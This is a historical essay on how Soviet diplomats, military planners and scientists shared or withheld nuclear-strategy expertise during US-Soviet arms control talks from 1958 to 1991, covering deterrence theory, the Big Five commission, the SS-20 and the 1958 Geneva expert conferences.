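# Soviet expertise in nuclear arms control and the problem of unequal expert communities

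## The negotiations, the weapons and the kinds of expertise involved

Between 1958 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over where they could test nuclear weapons, how many missiles they could deploy and what defences they could build. The Soviet Union designed its own warheads, missiles and submarines, and its officers planned how to use them. Yet Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, told a conference in 1994, to laughter, that he and his fellow diplomats had learned all they knew about nuclear war from American sources (Savranskaya and Welch, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, conference transcript).

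There are several kinds of knowledge about nuclear weapons. A person can know how a missile works without knowing why a country that has it might be tempted to attack first. Someone who knows both may still be unable to draft a limit that the other side can verify.

### Deterrence and the first strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a punishing response. The historian Benjamin Wilson (2025), in *Strange Stability*, traces the word to criminology, where it described the effect of punishment on would-be criminals. Lawyers who had moved into American nuclear policy brought the word with them in the early 1950s. In 1954 the political scientist William Kaufmann added a condition that strategists have used ever since, that the threat must be credible. A state must have both the ability and the clear intention to carry it out. Kaufmann doubted that the American threats of the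 day met this test. It was doubtful, for example, that the United States would sacrifice New York because Soviet troops had overrun West Berlin.

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces. A second strike is the retaliation that the surviving forces can deliver. Deterrence depends on the ability to deliver a second strike, so a country with a thousand bombers parked in the open may have very little deterrent despite its huge arsenal. American strategists therefore wanted to put missiles in hardened underground silos or in submarines that an enemy could not find.

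Strategic stability is a state in which neither side gains by striking first or by building more weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling connected these two conditions at a 1960 summer study, whose papers are excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012). He argued that the arms race may have no limit if both sides build forces for striking first, but may level off if both build forces for retaliation. This is because a first-strike force has to grow whenever its targets do, while a retaliatory force only has to be large enough to survive an attack and hurt the attacker.

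### Multiple warheads, throw-weight and missile defence

The first intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles that could fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, carried one warhead each. In the 1970s both countries deployed missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs).

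An example with invented numbers shows why this mattered. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos and nothing else, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys about 80 silos. The victim then has 20 missiles and the attacker has none, so there is little reason to strike first. If every missile instead carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two at each of the victim's silos by firing only 20 missiles. Each silo has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, chance of surviving both. About four of the victim's missiles remain, carrying 40 warheads, while the attacker still has 80 missiles and 800 warheads.

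The two forces were identical before the attack, and a treaty that set equal numbers of missiles would have permitted both. Each side knows that the other can make the same calculation, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire before its own missiles are destroyed. This result depends heavily on accuracy. If a warhead has only a 20 per cent chance of destroying a silo, the same attack leaves the other side with about 64 missiles and 640 warheads for retaliation.

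Throw-weight is the payload a missile can carry towards its targets, including the warheads and the equipment that releases them. More throw-weight allows more warheads or bigger ones. The Soviet Union's very large land-based missiles, known as "heavy" missiles, became the main American worry of the 1970s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2021), critics of the SALT II treaty argued that heavy missiles would let the Soviet Union target every American ICBM in a first strike, even under equal limits on launchers. They called this a "window of vulnerability".

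The example overstates the danger because it leaves out submarines. SALT II's supporters replied that the United States led in submarine warheads, which a first strike could not destroy, and in heavy bombers. Harold Brown, the defence secretary under President Carter, told the 1994 conference he had worried that a Soviet planner might persuade the leadership during a crisis that striking first would be to its advantage. Savranskaya and Welch record that he also said he had always found the scenario hard to believe.

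An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) intercepts incoming missiles. Soviet leaders were baffled when Americans first proposed limiting this defensive weapon, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). The numbers above help to explain the proposal. A hundred interceptors could do little against an opening attack of 1,000 warheads, but they might stop most of a depleted retaliation by 40. A rival can therefore see even a modest defence as part of a plan to strike first and then block the retaliation.

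None of this reasoning is engineering, and some of it depended on a country's geography. Nikolai Sokov (2019) points out in *US-Soviet Arms Control During Détente* that Americans worked out which weapons were "stabilising" mainly for American conditions. They ranked submarines first, but submarines offered the Soviet Union less safety because it had poor access to the open ocean. Sokov judges that from 1969 onwards the two governments negotiated without a common theory of stability beyond some general ideas, and that the talks took more time and effort as a result. A Soviet negotiator who resisted an American argument might not have understood it, or might have understood it and seen that it suited American geography.

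### The talks from 1958 to 1991

The talks began with a scientific problem, how to detect secret nuclear tests, which experts from East and West studied in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes the meeting as in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. It ended in agreed conclusions. A second Geneva conference, on preventing surprise attack, opened on 10 November and adjourned on 18 December without settling its agenda. The N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva* reported a complaint by Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, that the West wanted control posts on Soviet soil to gather military information. Later proposals for inspection met the same suspicion.

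Formal talks on a test ban between the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States opened on 31 October 1958. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, in *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests* (1970), they lasted until January 1962 and then moved to a larger disarmament committee. The test ban treaty came in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* dates the start of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) to November 1969. These talks ran in two rounds until 1979.

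The table lists the main agreements. Masters and Baumgartner's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control* covers the first two, and the figures for the rest come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Signed | Agreement | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water; underground testing continued |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states |
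| 1972 | ABM Treaty (SALT I) | Two defensive sites per country with up to 100 interceptor launchers each, cut to one site in 1974; no defence of the whole national territory |
| 1972 | Interim Agreement (SALT I) | Froze ICBM launchers at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet; capped submarine missile launchers at 710 and 950 |
| 1979 | SALT II (never ratified) | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers each, falling to 2,250, with lower ceilings for multiple-warhead missiles |
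| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 300 to 3,400 miles: some 1,750 Soviet and 846 American |
| 1991 | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) | 6,000 warheads, by the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers each; at most 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs |

The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, but it did not limit bombers or warhead numbers, where the United States was ahead. Congress disliked the inequality and required equal limits in future agreements. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, accepted equal ceilings of 2,400 delivery vehicles and 1,320 multiple-warhead systems, according to the Nuclear Museum. The two sides needed nearly five more years to turn that framework into SALT II. President Carter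 withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), announced in March 1983, reopened the question of missile defence that the ABM Treaty had settled. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles that November, when the first new American missiles reached Europe, and returned in 1985. The series of treaties limiting long-range weapons ended on 5 February 2026, when New START, a successor to the 1991 START treaty, expired.

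The historian James Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, shows that Schelling was pleased with arms control in 1972 and unhappy with it by 1985. The 1972 agreements froze launchers at rough parity and left both countries open to retaliation. After that, Schelling complained, the negotiators argued over numbers while accuracy and warheads per target kept rising, which is the problem in the worked example. Cameron's explanation is that stability was never the only purpose. Both governments also wanted to keep West Germany and other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and to contain restlessness among their allies and at home. A Soviet diplomat could understand those aims without having read Schelling. Ignorance of strategic theory was a handicap in part of the negotiations, but Cameron's account suggests that a large part did not require it.

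### The American civilians

The American lead in this kind of thinking was recent. After the 1958 conferences, James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, passed on his committee's view that the country needed better preparation and a deeper understanding of the technical problems of arms limitation, in a *Letter From Killian to Herter*. Over the next few years, a civilian community formed to study those problems. Some of its members worked at RAND, a research corporation that had grown out of an Air Force project, and others at universities, above all Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 1960 summer study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, brought together Schelling, the physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, the lawyer Louis Sohn and Henry Rowen of RAND, among others. According to Arms Control Wonk, it led to two of the field's founding books, Schelling and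 Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* and a collection edited by Donald Brennan. The collection first appeared as an issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, according to the Academy's *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*. Anyone could read it there, including Soviet officials. In 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave the subject a permanent staff inside the government. The agency led the test-ban negotiations in Geneva, according to *Scientific Federal Agencies & the United States Negotiation*, while the Atomic Energy Commission studied fallout and the president's science advisers reported to the White House. People moved between these bodies, and many kept publishing openly.

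In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Wilson argues that American arms-control experts were never independent of the military establishment. He says they represented weapons contractors and other powerful institutions, consistently favored more weapons research, and wanted to protect retaliatory forces before they had a theory of stability to justify it. If he is right, American and Soviet specialists were both close to the weapons business, and the difference was that the Americans could publish, disagree with their government and argue with foreigners.

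### Expert communities, and where expertise sits

Political scientists call a group like this an epistemic community, or expert community. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, defined it as a network of professionals with recognized competence in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in that field. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy enterprise.

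In Haas's account, governments turn to such experts when they are uncertain, when success depends on another state's choices and they can only partly estimate the consequences of their own. Raw data does not help much then, so they need someone to interpret how a process works. Nuclear strategy fits this closely, since nobody had ever fought a war between two nuclear powers. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) gives the American community a key role in creating the international practice of arms control. Haas adds that political structures, at home and abroad, limit what any such community can achieve.

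The definition requires more than knowledge. The engineers in a missile design bureau have recognized competence, but they do not form an expert community if they share no policy aim and no official asks them what a treaty should include.

Arms control draws on three kinds of expertise. Weapons engineers know what the weapons can do. Strategic theorists study how nuclear forces deter, provoke or limit war. Experts in negotiation and verification draft definitions and counting rules and work out how to detect violations. SALT relied on satellites and other remote sensors for detection, and by 1987 the methods also included inspectors on the other side's territory. Experts of each kind can work inside the state, on the delegation, or in a community that can speak to foreigners.

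| | Inside the state | On the delegation | In a community that can speak to foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons engineering** | Designers and officers who know the range, accuracy and payload of the country's weapons | A delegate who can tell what a proposed limit would do to those weapons | Scientists who can discuss with foreign colleagues whether an interceptor would work |
| **Strategic theory** | Planners who study who would gain from a first strike | A delegate who can explain, or dispute, the claim that a weapon is destabilising | Scholars who publish on deterrence and debate it abroad |
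| **Negotiation and verification** | Officials who know the earlier drafts and what the satellites can see | A delegate who can write a counting rule | Specialists who can try out an inspection scheme on foreign counterparts |

A country can be strong in one kind of expertise and have almost none of another. In 1958 the United States had excellent weapons laboratories but, if Killian and his committee were right, too little study of how to limit the weapons. In 1969 the Soviet Union had the engineers and the war planners, but little of what they knew reached the diplomats. In a part of the 1994 transcript held by the National Security Archive, Dobrynin called this a gap in communications rather than a disagreement. Such a gap can persist however much the state as a whole knows, because the people with the knowledge may not be allowed to share it with the negotiators.

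## Who in Moscow knew about nuclear strategy and who decided

The General Staff, the military's central planning body, and research institutes run by the armed services and the missile industry had the knowledge that Soviet diplomats lacked. They worked in secret, and the General Staff's archives are still closed. Much of what outsiders know comes from John Hines, an American army officer turned analyst of Soviet forces, who began interviewing Soviet planners as the Cold War ended. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) includes records of his conversations with more than twenty Soviet officers, weapons designers and party officials.

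Hines also sought documents, but he got nothing useful from the defence ministry or the Communist Party for the years after 1960, so the evidence comes mostly from his interviews. He asked everyone the same questions where he could, tried to see people alone, and re-interviewed the best informed over several years. He checked their answers against lectures from the General Staff's academy, which an Afghan colonel had copied out in the 1970s and later gave to the Americans. These precautions help more with the broad picture than with who said what to whom in 1973. According to OSD Net Assessment's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, the Pentagon's edition of the interviews, many subjects disliked tape recorders, and some records are summaries that the interviewer wrote from memory. The General Staff officers also had a grievance, because they believed the arms manufacturers had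 beaten them.

### What the planners calculated

Vitalii Tsygichko, an artillery officer who joined the General Staff in 1964, worked on its first large mathematical model, which examined whether missiles in silos could survive an attack. Between 1964 and 1966, test crews at the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site in Kazakhstan put real missiles in full-size silos and set off charges at distances from 20 metres to over a kilometre. They hid the work from American satellites under a screen of perhaps a square kilometre. A ground-level explosion within a kilometre was very likely to disable the missile, if only by jamming the silo door, so a single warhead could typically disable two silos less than two kilometres apart. Tsygichko calculated from older nuclear test data that an explosion in the air was only 15 to 25 per cent as effective.

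After a briefing in 1966, the military leadership decided to space silos further apart and to develop mobile missiles. Satellite photographs showed American missiles grouped close together under light cover. Soviet planners assumed that American analysts had run similar tests and knew how vulnerable such missiles were, so they concluded that the United States must intend to fire them first. The planners competently applied the same reasoning as the worked example in the previous section, but they had nobody who could put their conclusion to an American and hear the reply.

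The planners also studied their own second strike. Aleksei Kalashnikov headed the science committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. He calculated that after a full-scale attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles. The Rocket Forces' research institute put the figure at 10 per cent. The weak point was communications, and Kalashnikov's report to the General Staff led to some modernisation.

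The planners' theory differed from the American one. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed that institute, told Hines that Soviet experts avoided the word "deterrence" for their own doctrine. They spoke of "not allowing" the United States to believe that it could strike without suffering a devastating reply. This resembles Kaufmann's idea of a credible threat. But the planners thought the nuclear balance was inherently unstable, because better accuracy or larger numbers could upset it at any time. They believed that only a clear Soviet advantage was secure. Hines found no sign that they had ever considered accepting mutual vulnerability. Their theory included nothing like Schelling's idea that an arms race levels off once both sides build for retaliation.

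### Tsygichko's models of a war in Europe

From 1967 to 1977 Tsygichko ran a department at NII-6, a military intelligence institute, that modelled war in Europe. The department used one model to estimate how much nuclear use a "front", the Soviet term for a group of armies, could absorb and still advance. The modellers began with each side firing 20 per cent of its available nuclear weapons, found the losses too great, and kept lowering the figure until they reached 2 per cent. Even then, all movement stopped for two days while the surviving commanders worked out what they had left, and it was doubtful whether the front could resume its offensive.

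In 1972 and 1973 his institute also studied a standing plan for nuclear strikes on every NATO airfield. Because the wind in Europe blows mostly eastwards, the worst contamination would have fallen on the Warsaw Pact's own troops, Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. A slightly earlier General Staff study of a global exchange predicted serious damage to the climate of the northern hemisphere, about a decade before scientists brought "nuclear winter" to public attention.

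The General Staff's Main Operations Directorate, which drew up the war plans, spent six months checking the European model and confirmed it, but one of the General Staff's assumptions still looks questionable. Soviet scientists had concluded from experiments on animals that a blast pressure of 7 pounds per square inch would kill a person, whereas American scientists put the threshold near 40. Soviet planners therefore expected far heavier casualties than the Americans did from the same explosions. If the Soviet figure was too low, the models may have underestimated how much nuclear use it would take to stop an army. Specialists in both countries would have seen the disagreement if the research had been published openly.

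Tsygichko gave two accounts of who rejected the findings, and the interviews do not show which is correct. In an interview in December 1990, he said that he briefed Viktor Kulikov, the Chief of the General Staff, in 1973, and that Kulikov ordered him to change the conclusions or retire. He refused and kept his post, but his superiors classified the work so highly that almost nobody could read it. In a later manuscript, which Hines also used, he wrote that the General Staff accepted the findings and passed them to the party's Central Committee, whose departments supervised the ministries. The Central Committee rejected them and told the General Staff to continue modernising its nuclear weapons for Europe.

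The conclusion is better supported than the account of how it was received. Sergei Akhromeev, who became Chief of the General Staff in 1984, said separately that even conservative generals had come to believe by the early 1970s that nuclear weapons had no real military use. Field commanders heard much less about the findings. Tsygichko recalled that their exercise maps still showed contamination as balloon shapes that an army could drive around. He thought that Kulikov and his colleagues fully understood the findings but could not accept them, because that would mean admitting that nobody could win a nuclear war and would justify a smaller army.

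The political leaders knew even less, partly by choice. Andrian Danilevich, a general who advised successive chiefs of the General Staff on doctrine, described a 1972 exercise in which officers showed Brezhnev the results of a simulated American first strike. In the simulation, the strike killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of the country's industry. When the officers asked Brezhnev to press a button to retaliate, he turned pale and repeatedly asked the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, whether this was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said that the political leadership did not take part in another nuclear exercise before 1990 and left the planning of nuclear war to the military.

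### Who could see what

Secrecy kept the specialists apart from one another as well as from foreigners. Akhromeev told Hines that the General Staff would probably not brief a KGB officer on its secrets, especially one bound for an embassy in the West. Akhromeev was trying to discredit a KGB defector at the time, but other testimony describes similar barriers. The eight to ten ministries that built weapons held much of the technical information about them. Vladimir Rubanov, a former aviation ministry official, called information "trading material", and the Foreign Ministry had little of it.

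The military and the industrial ministries each had research institutes, which might bring rival studies of the same missile to the same meeting. The quality of the analysis seems to have mattered little. Tsygichko attended two General Staff reviews of new weapons. One approved its weapon and the other rejected its weapon with volumes of evidence, but both weapons went into production on schedule. Iurii Mozzhorin, who directed the missile industry's main research institute for thirty years, remembered being the only opponent of a proposal at one council. After the other side had argued for two and a half hours, another man at the meeting pointed to his watch to signal to the chairman that it was time to stop. Mozzhorin protested and finished his presentation, but it did not affect the decision. A defence official told him afterwards that they could not doubt the General Designer.

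The party could get a second opinion from outside the military when it wanted one, at least if a retired colonel with a security clearance ran the review. Tsygichko left the army in 1977 because he thought his superiors were suppressing or ignoring his department's best work, and moved to a systems research institute of the Academy of Sciences. Late in 1979 the Central Committee put him in charge of an independent review of the General Staff's estimates of the threat from China. He used the committee's authority to obtain the military data he needed, and drew on some sixty analysts, most of them from the Academy. They concluded that China posed no serious threat over the next fifteen years. The General Staff disagreed but signed without written reservations.

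### The Big Five and the Little Five

Savel'yev and Detinov, who took part in setting Soviet negotiating positions, wrote the main insiders' account of the process, *The Big Five* (1995). The title refers to a commission of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that supervised the negotiations. They date the commission to 1969, the year SALT began, although other accounts place it in the 1970s. It was named after the five institutions represented on it: the Central Committee, the Foreign Ministry, the Defence Ministry, the KGB and the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated arms production. A working group called the Little Five served under the Big Five.

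Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness*, an article on the making of the 1991 START treaty, describes the route a proposal took. The Little Five, usually chaired by the first deputy chief of the General Staff, included officials from the Foreign Ministry, the KGB and the arms industry, officers from the rocket forces, navy and air force, researchers from the military and industrial institutes, and experts from the Academy of Sciences. They argued over a proposal, such as a limit on throw-weight, and sent an agreed conclusion to the Big Five. The ministers and party secretaries in the Big Five discussed it and passed their decision to the Politburo for approval. The approved position became the delegation's instructions. The Politburo seldom changed anything at this stage. Akhromeev recalled that, under Brezhnev, it accepted nearly all the recommendations of its security and defence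 group without amendment.

A diplomat or an academic could object in the Little Five, but a general chaired it and the military had most of the data. A study of Russian arms control by the American research organisation CNA (2024) describes the two Fives as a useful model of a process in which every interested institution takes part. But CNA warns that the military's influence in such a process depends on how far it can monopolise information and limit the role of civilians.

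The civilians on the Big Five were not necessarily a check on the arms programme either. Its first chairman, Dmitry Ustinov, was a civilian who had spent his career building weapons. The unusual member was Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician and president of the Academy of Sciences, whom Brezhnev trusted to understand questions he could not follow himself. At a Defence Council meeting near Yalta in July 1969, Keldysh and Ustinov drafted what one of Ustinov's aides called practically a military doctrine for the country. It favoured missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate, rather than larger numbers of vulnerable ones. The two men persuaded the Soviet leadership to adopt this second-strike policy four months before SALT opened, but Grechko, who preferred large numbers of missiles and striking first, obstructed it for years.

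The table compares the early commission's members, as Hines lists them, with the people who, according to the Luxembourg Forum, usually attended during the START negotiations.

| Seat | Early 1970s | START negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Dmitry Ustinov, party secretary for the defence industry | Lev Zaikov, Politburo member |
| Defence | Andrei Grechko, minister | Dmitry Yazov, minister, and Mikhail Moiseev, Chief of the General Staff |
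| Foreign Ministry | Andrei Gromyko | Eduard Shevardnadze |
| KGB | Yuri Andropov | Vladimir Kryuchkov |
| Arms industry | Leonid Smirnov, head of the Military-Industrial Commission | An expert, sometimes invited |
| Academy of Sciences | Mstislav Keldysh | Nobody listed |

Zaikov took over after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and his commission covered conventional as well as nuclear weapons. The arguments could be fierce. During a discussion of heavy missiles and throw-weight, Zaikov asked the chief Soviet negotiator in Geneva, "Who do you work for? For us or for them?" A negotiator who relayed an American argument to Moscow could evidently still look disloyal.

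Politicians were taking a closer interest in the military generally. The CIA's Directorate of Intelligence judged in *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) that party control had been tightening since Gorbachev took office, and that the military's failure to stop a light aircraft from landing on Red Square in May 1987 had made this plain. The weapons programmes were slower to change. Rubanov said in 1991 that the political reforms had been deep but had done little to change how the country decided what to build. If the list of those attending is complete, the commission no longer had a seat for an independent scientist who could speak to the leadership as an equal.

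### The General Staff's treaty department

The General Staff had a department for treaties and law, headed in the mid-1980s by Nikolai Chervov, who had come from military intelligence. In 1979 Chervov asked Tsygichko to find out whether an American book on the weakness of the Soviet economy relied on espionage, and Tsygichko found that it used only published sources. By the 1980s, then, the General Staff had officers who knew the weapons, read American work and specialised in negotiation.

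The clearest example of their work is the plan to abolish all nuclear weapons that Gorbachev announced in January 1986. Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that it came from the military rather than from Gorbachev's reforming advisers. Akhromeev and Chervov began work on it secretly with a few General Staff experts in the spring of 1985. Akhromeev then told Georgy Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister, who supported it. The draft was mostly ready by midsummer, but the drafters held it back until they thought both Gorbachev and the Americans might welcome it. Viktor Starodubov, another general who specialised in arms control, wrote in his memoirs that the moment came after Gorbachev met Reagan in Geneva that November.

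Akhromeev informed the defence minister only at the end of December, while Kornienko took the draft to Shevardnadze. Chervov took the draft to Gorbachev, who was on holiday in Crimea, and the Politburo considered it in early January. A major arms control proposal had existed for most of a year before Shevardnadze, the foreign minister who would have to negotiate it, learned of it.

The plan also suited the military officers who drafted it. Savranskaya and Blanton point out that it would have removed American nuclear missiles from Europe and left the Soviet advantage in conventional forces intact. Anatoly Chernyaev, one of Gorbachev's advisers, admired the announcement at the time but later thought that the military had meant it mainly as propaganda. The department had real expertise, but the political leaders who relied on it had few other people to tell them which parts of a proposal served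 the General Staff rather than the country.

Generals also wrote much of the inside history. Starodubov wrote memoirs, Akhromeev wrote a book with Kornienko, and Nikolai Detinov, who co-wrote *The Big Five*, was a lieutenant general. Their accounts are indispensable on procedure, but generals are less likely to dwell on what the military kept from everyone else.

### The SS-20

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, an accurate mobile missile that could reach targets across Western Europe from Soviet territory. The missile was meant to strengthen the Soviet position, but NATO responded by deploying new American missiles in Europe from late 1983, including the Pershing II, which Gorbachev compared to a gun pressed to the Soviet temple. In 1987 he agreed to eliminate the SS-20 under the INF Treaty.

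The usual account of the decision comes from Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the Central Committee's defence industry department from 1967 to 1985. Savranskaya and Blanton report from his interview that the party secretaries responsible for defence and the arms industry made it with the defence minister alone, without the political leadership or any expert advice. The missile design bureaus and factories pushed hard for it. Savranskaya and Blanton treat it as an example of the arms industry driving decisions without real thought for the political consequences.

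Kataev was well placed to know, and he was criticising the system he had served. His account also fits what others told Hines about missiles in general. When a missile factory director asked Ustinov to take a few dozen more missiles than the army needed, Ustinov asked what he would do with them. "How will we feed the workers?" the director replied, and Ustinov took the missiles. A separate Politburo commission, chaired by Brezhnev, handled missile development. Its members included Grechko, all the ministers of the defence industries, the chief designers and academics who worked for them. Boris Strogonov, one of its secretaries, said a few individuals made the decisions and the Defence Council then approved them as a formality. His list of members includes no diplomat, so the commission could apparently approve a missile without hearing from anyone who would have to negotiate over it.

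Still, the story rests on one man's memory, and parts of it are doubtful. Savranskaya and Blanton connect the decision with Ustinov's time as defence minister, which began in April 1976. But the first missiles were deployed that same year, and a missile takes many years to design and test, so the leadership must have approved the SS-20's development while Grechko was minister and Ustinov was still the party's secretary for the defence industry. Ustinov could have backed the missile from either post, but his appointment as minister cannot explain why it was developed.

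Other witnesses gave military reasons for the build-up. Gelii Batenin, a general who had worked for Akhromeev, said that the General Staff saw the SS-20 as a shield. If it deterred NATO from using nuclear weapons first, the Warsaw Pact could hope to win a war in Europe with conventional forces. Tsygichko agreed that the build-up was largely meant to keep a war conventional. Vigil (2014), in *Elusive Equality*, explains the arms race in Europe more broadly, arguing that the Soviet Union, the United States and NATO's European members all claimed to want equality but defined it in conflicting ways. Any of these reasons could have been present at the start, but they could also have come later, since Danilevich complained that under Ustinov strategists often had to build their objectives around weapons that industry had already produced.

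The evidence is therefore weak for the claim that the SS-20 had no purpose beyond keeping factories busy, but stronger for the narrower claim that nobody outside the military and the arms industry advised on it. The leadership still had some expertise to draw on. If Tsygichko's later account is right, the Central Committee had already received and rejected research, endorsed by the General Staff, that undermined the case for modernising nuclear forces in Europe. His models could show what the weapons would do to an advancing army, but not how West European governments would react to a new missile aimed at them. In Kataev's account, no one involved in the decision was responsible for considering that reaction.

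## How scientists' meetings carried the case against missile defence to Moscow

On missile defence, Soviet leaders did hear from people outside the military and the arms industry, and some of the arguments they heard came from the United States. During the 1960s American physicists and officials argued that missile defences would make the arms race worse. Soviet representatives rejected the argument for years, but in 1972 their government signed a treaty that came close to banning such defences. The practice of sending experts to discuss arms control had begun with the two Geneva conferences of 1958.

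### The two conferences of 1958

The United States proposed the conference on detecting nuclear tests. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before any political talks began. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first called this a delaying tactic and objected that experts could not solve political problems. He accepted in May 1958, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

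The Americans treated it as a scientific meeting. Their chairman, the physicist James Fisk, was considered neutral on a test ban, and the administration balanced an opponent of the ban, Ernest Lawrence, with a moderate supporter, Robert Bacher. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) notes that the only diplomats who went with them were junior advisers. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, said he did not expect them to need political guidance. Nobody in Washington had decided how small an explosion the system had to detect.

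The Soviet team was just as strong in science. Its chairman, the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, had worked on the sputnik programme, and its members included the Nobel-winning chemist Nikolai Semenov, the physicist Igor Tamm and the seismologist Mikhail Sadovsky. It also included a senior diplomat, Semen Tsarapkin, who never spoke in the formal sessions, though the other participants could see that he was helping to decide the Soviet position. In 1958 the Soviet scientists were thus working alongside a diplomat, while the American experts were out of touch with their government. Later, at SALT, Soviet diplomats would be cut off from what their own experts knew.

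The Soviet side spent the first two days asking for a promise that success would lead to a test ban, then dropped the demand. Scoville recalled that the Soviet scientists then argued mostly from theory and the Western ones from measurements. Semenov amused the Westerners by saying that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories. But the Soviet scientists did change their position on the distances at which pressure waves in the air would reveal a test. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that these distances were much shorter than the Soviet scientists had calculated. The Soviet side then accepted the Western draft with minor changes.

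Neither side would reveal how well its detection system worked. Fedorov tried to impress the Americans by saying that the Soviet Union had detected 32 explosions in that summer's Pacific tests, of which Washington had announced only 14. The Americans had planned 32, but two had failed to go off. Jacobson and Stein suggest that Soviet ships had been listening to American radio traffic.

The hardest question was how many control posts the system needed, because small underground explosions look like earthquakes on a seismograph. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts. The Western side estimated that these would identify 90 per cent of 20-kiloton underground explosions but only 5 per cent of one-kiloton ones. Two young American physicists, including the future defence secretary Harold Brown, calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts. The British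 physicist William Penney then proposed a compromise of about 170 land posts and several ships, which would work well for explosions of five kilotons or more. Fisk tried desperately to find out whether Washington could accept the risk that smaller explosions would go unidentified. He got no answer, but the two sides still agreed on Penney's system.

Scoville counted three Soviet political concessions: sampling flights over national territory with foreign observers aboard, 15 to 20 control posts inside the Soviet Union, and inspection of suspicious sites. Moscow had evidently approved them. The American delegation told Washington in *Telegram Denuc 103 From Geneva*, signed by Villard, that Fedorov's instructions seemed to have changed in important ways during the meeting. Villard reported in *Telegram Denuc 163 From Geneva* that Fisk refused to discuss Fedorov's later request for equal representation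 in the body that would run the system.

The conference on surprise attack began that November with different participants. TASS's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958) lists the Soviet delegates as Kuznetsov (the first deputy foreign minister), three generals and one other official. Kuznetsov argued that no safeguard against surprise attack would be reliable unless the powers also banned nuclear weapons and closed their foreign bases. The American delegation, under William Foster, had come to talk about inspection techniques. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) had planned for "discussions not negotiations". Foster insisted on speaking of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack, while Kuznetsov spoke of preventing it.

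A better agenda would probably not have saved the conference. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*, Foster told Dulles afterwards that secrecy was a valuable military asset for the Soviet Union. Hiding a missile base protected it as effectively as hardening it would. Seismologists could discuss earthquakes without giving away anything vital, but inspectors looking for signs of a surprise attack would have had to find out where the missiles were. Foster reported that the participants agreed it would be useless to resume on the same narrow technical basis.

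The agreed report on test detection did not last either. New American underground tests in October 1958 suggested that the system could reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons rather than five, as McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, recounts. When the experts met again in late 1959, they split along national lines. Barth gives the two formulas that they fitted to the same tests, with M for seismic magnitude and Y for the explosive yield in kilotons:

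- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The American and Soviet formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, but for a one-kiloton explosion the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than slightly larger ones, so a one-kiloton test could be confused with any of 25,000 earthquakes a year on the American figures, and any of 3,000 on the final Soviet figures.

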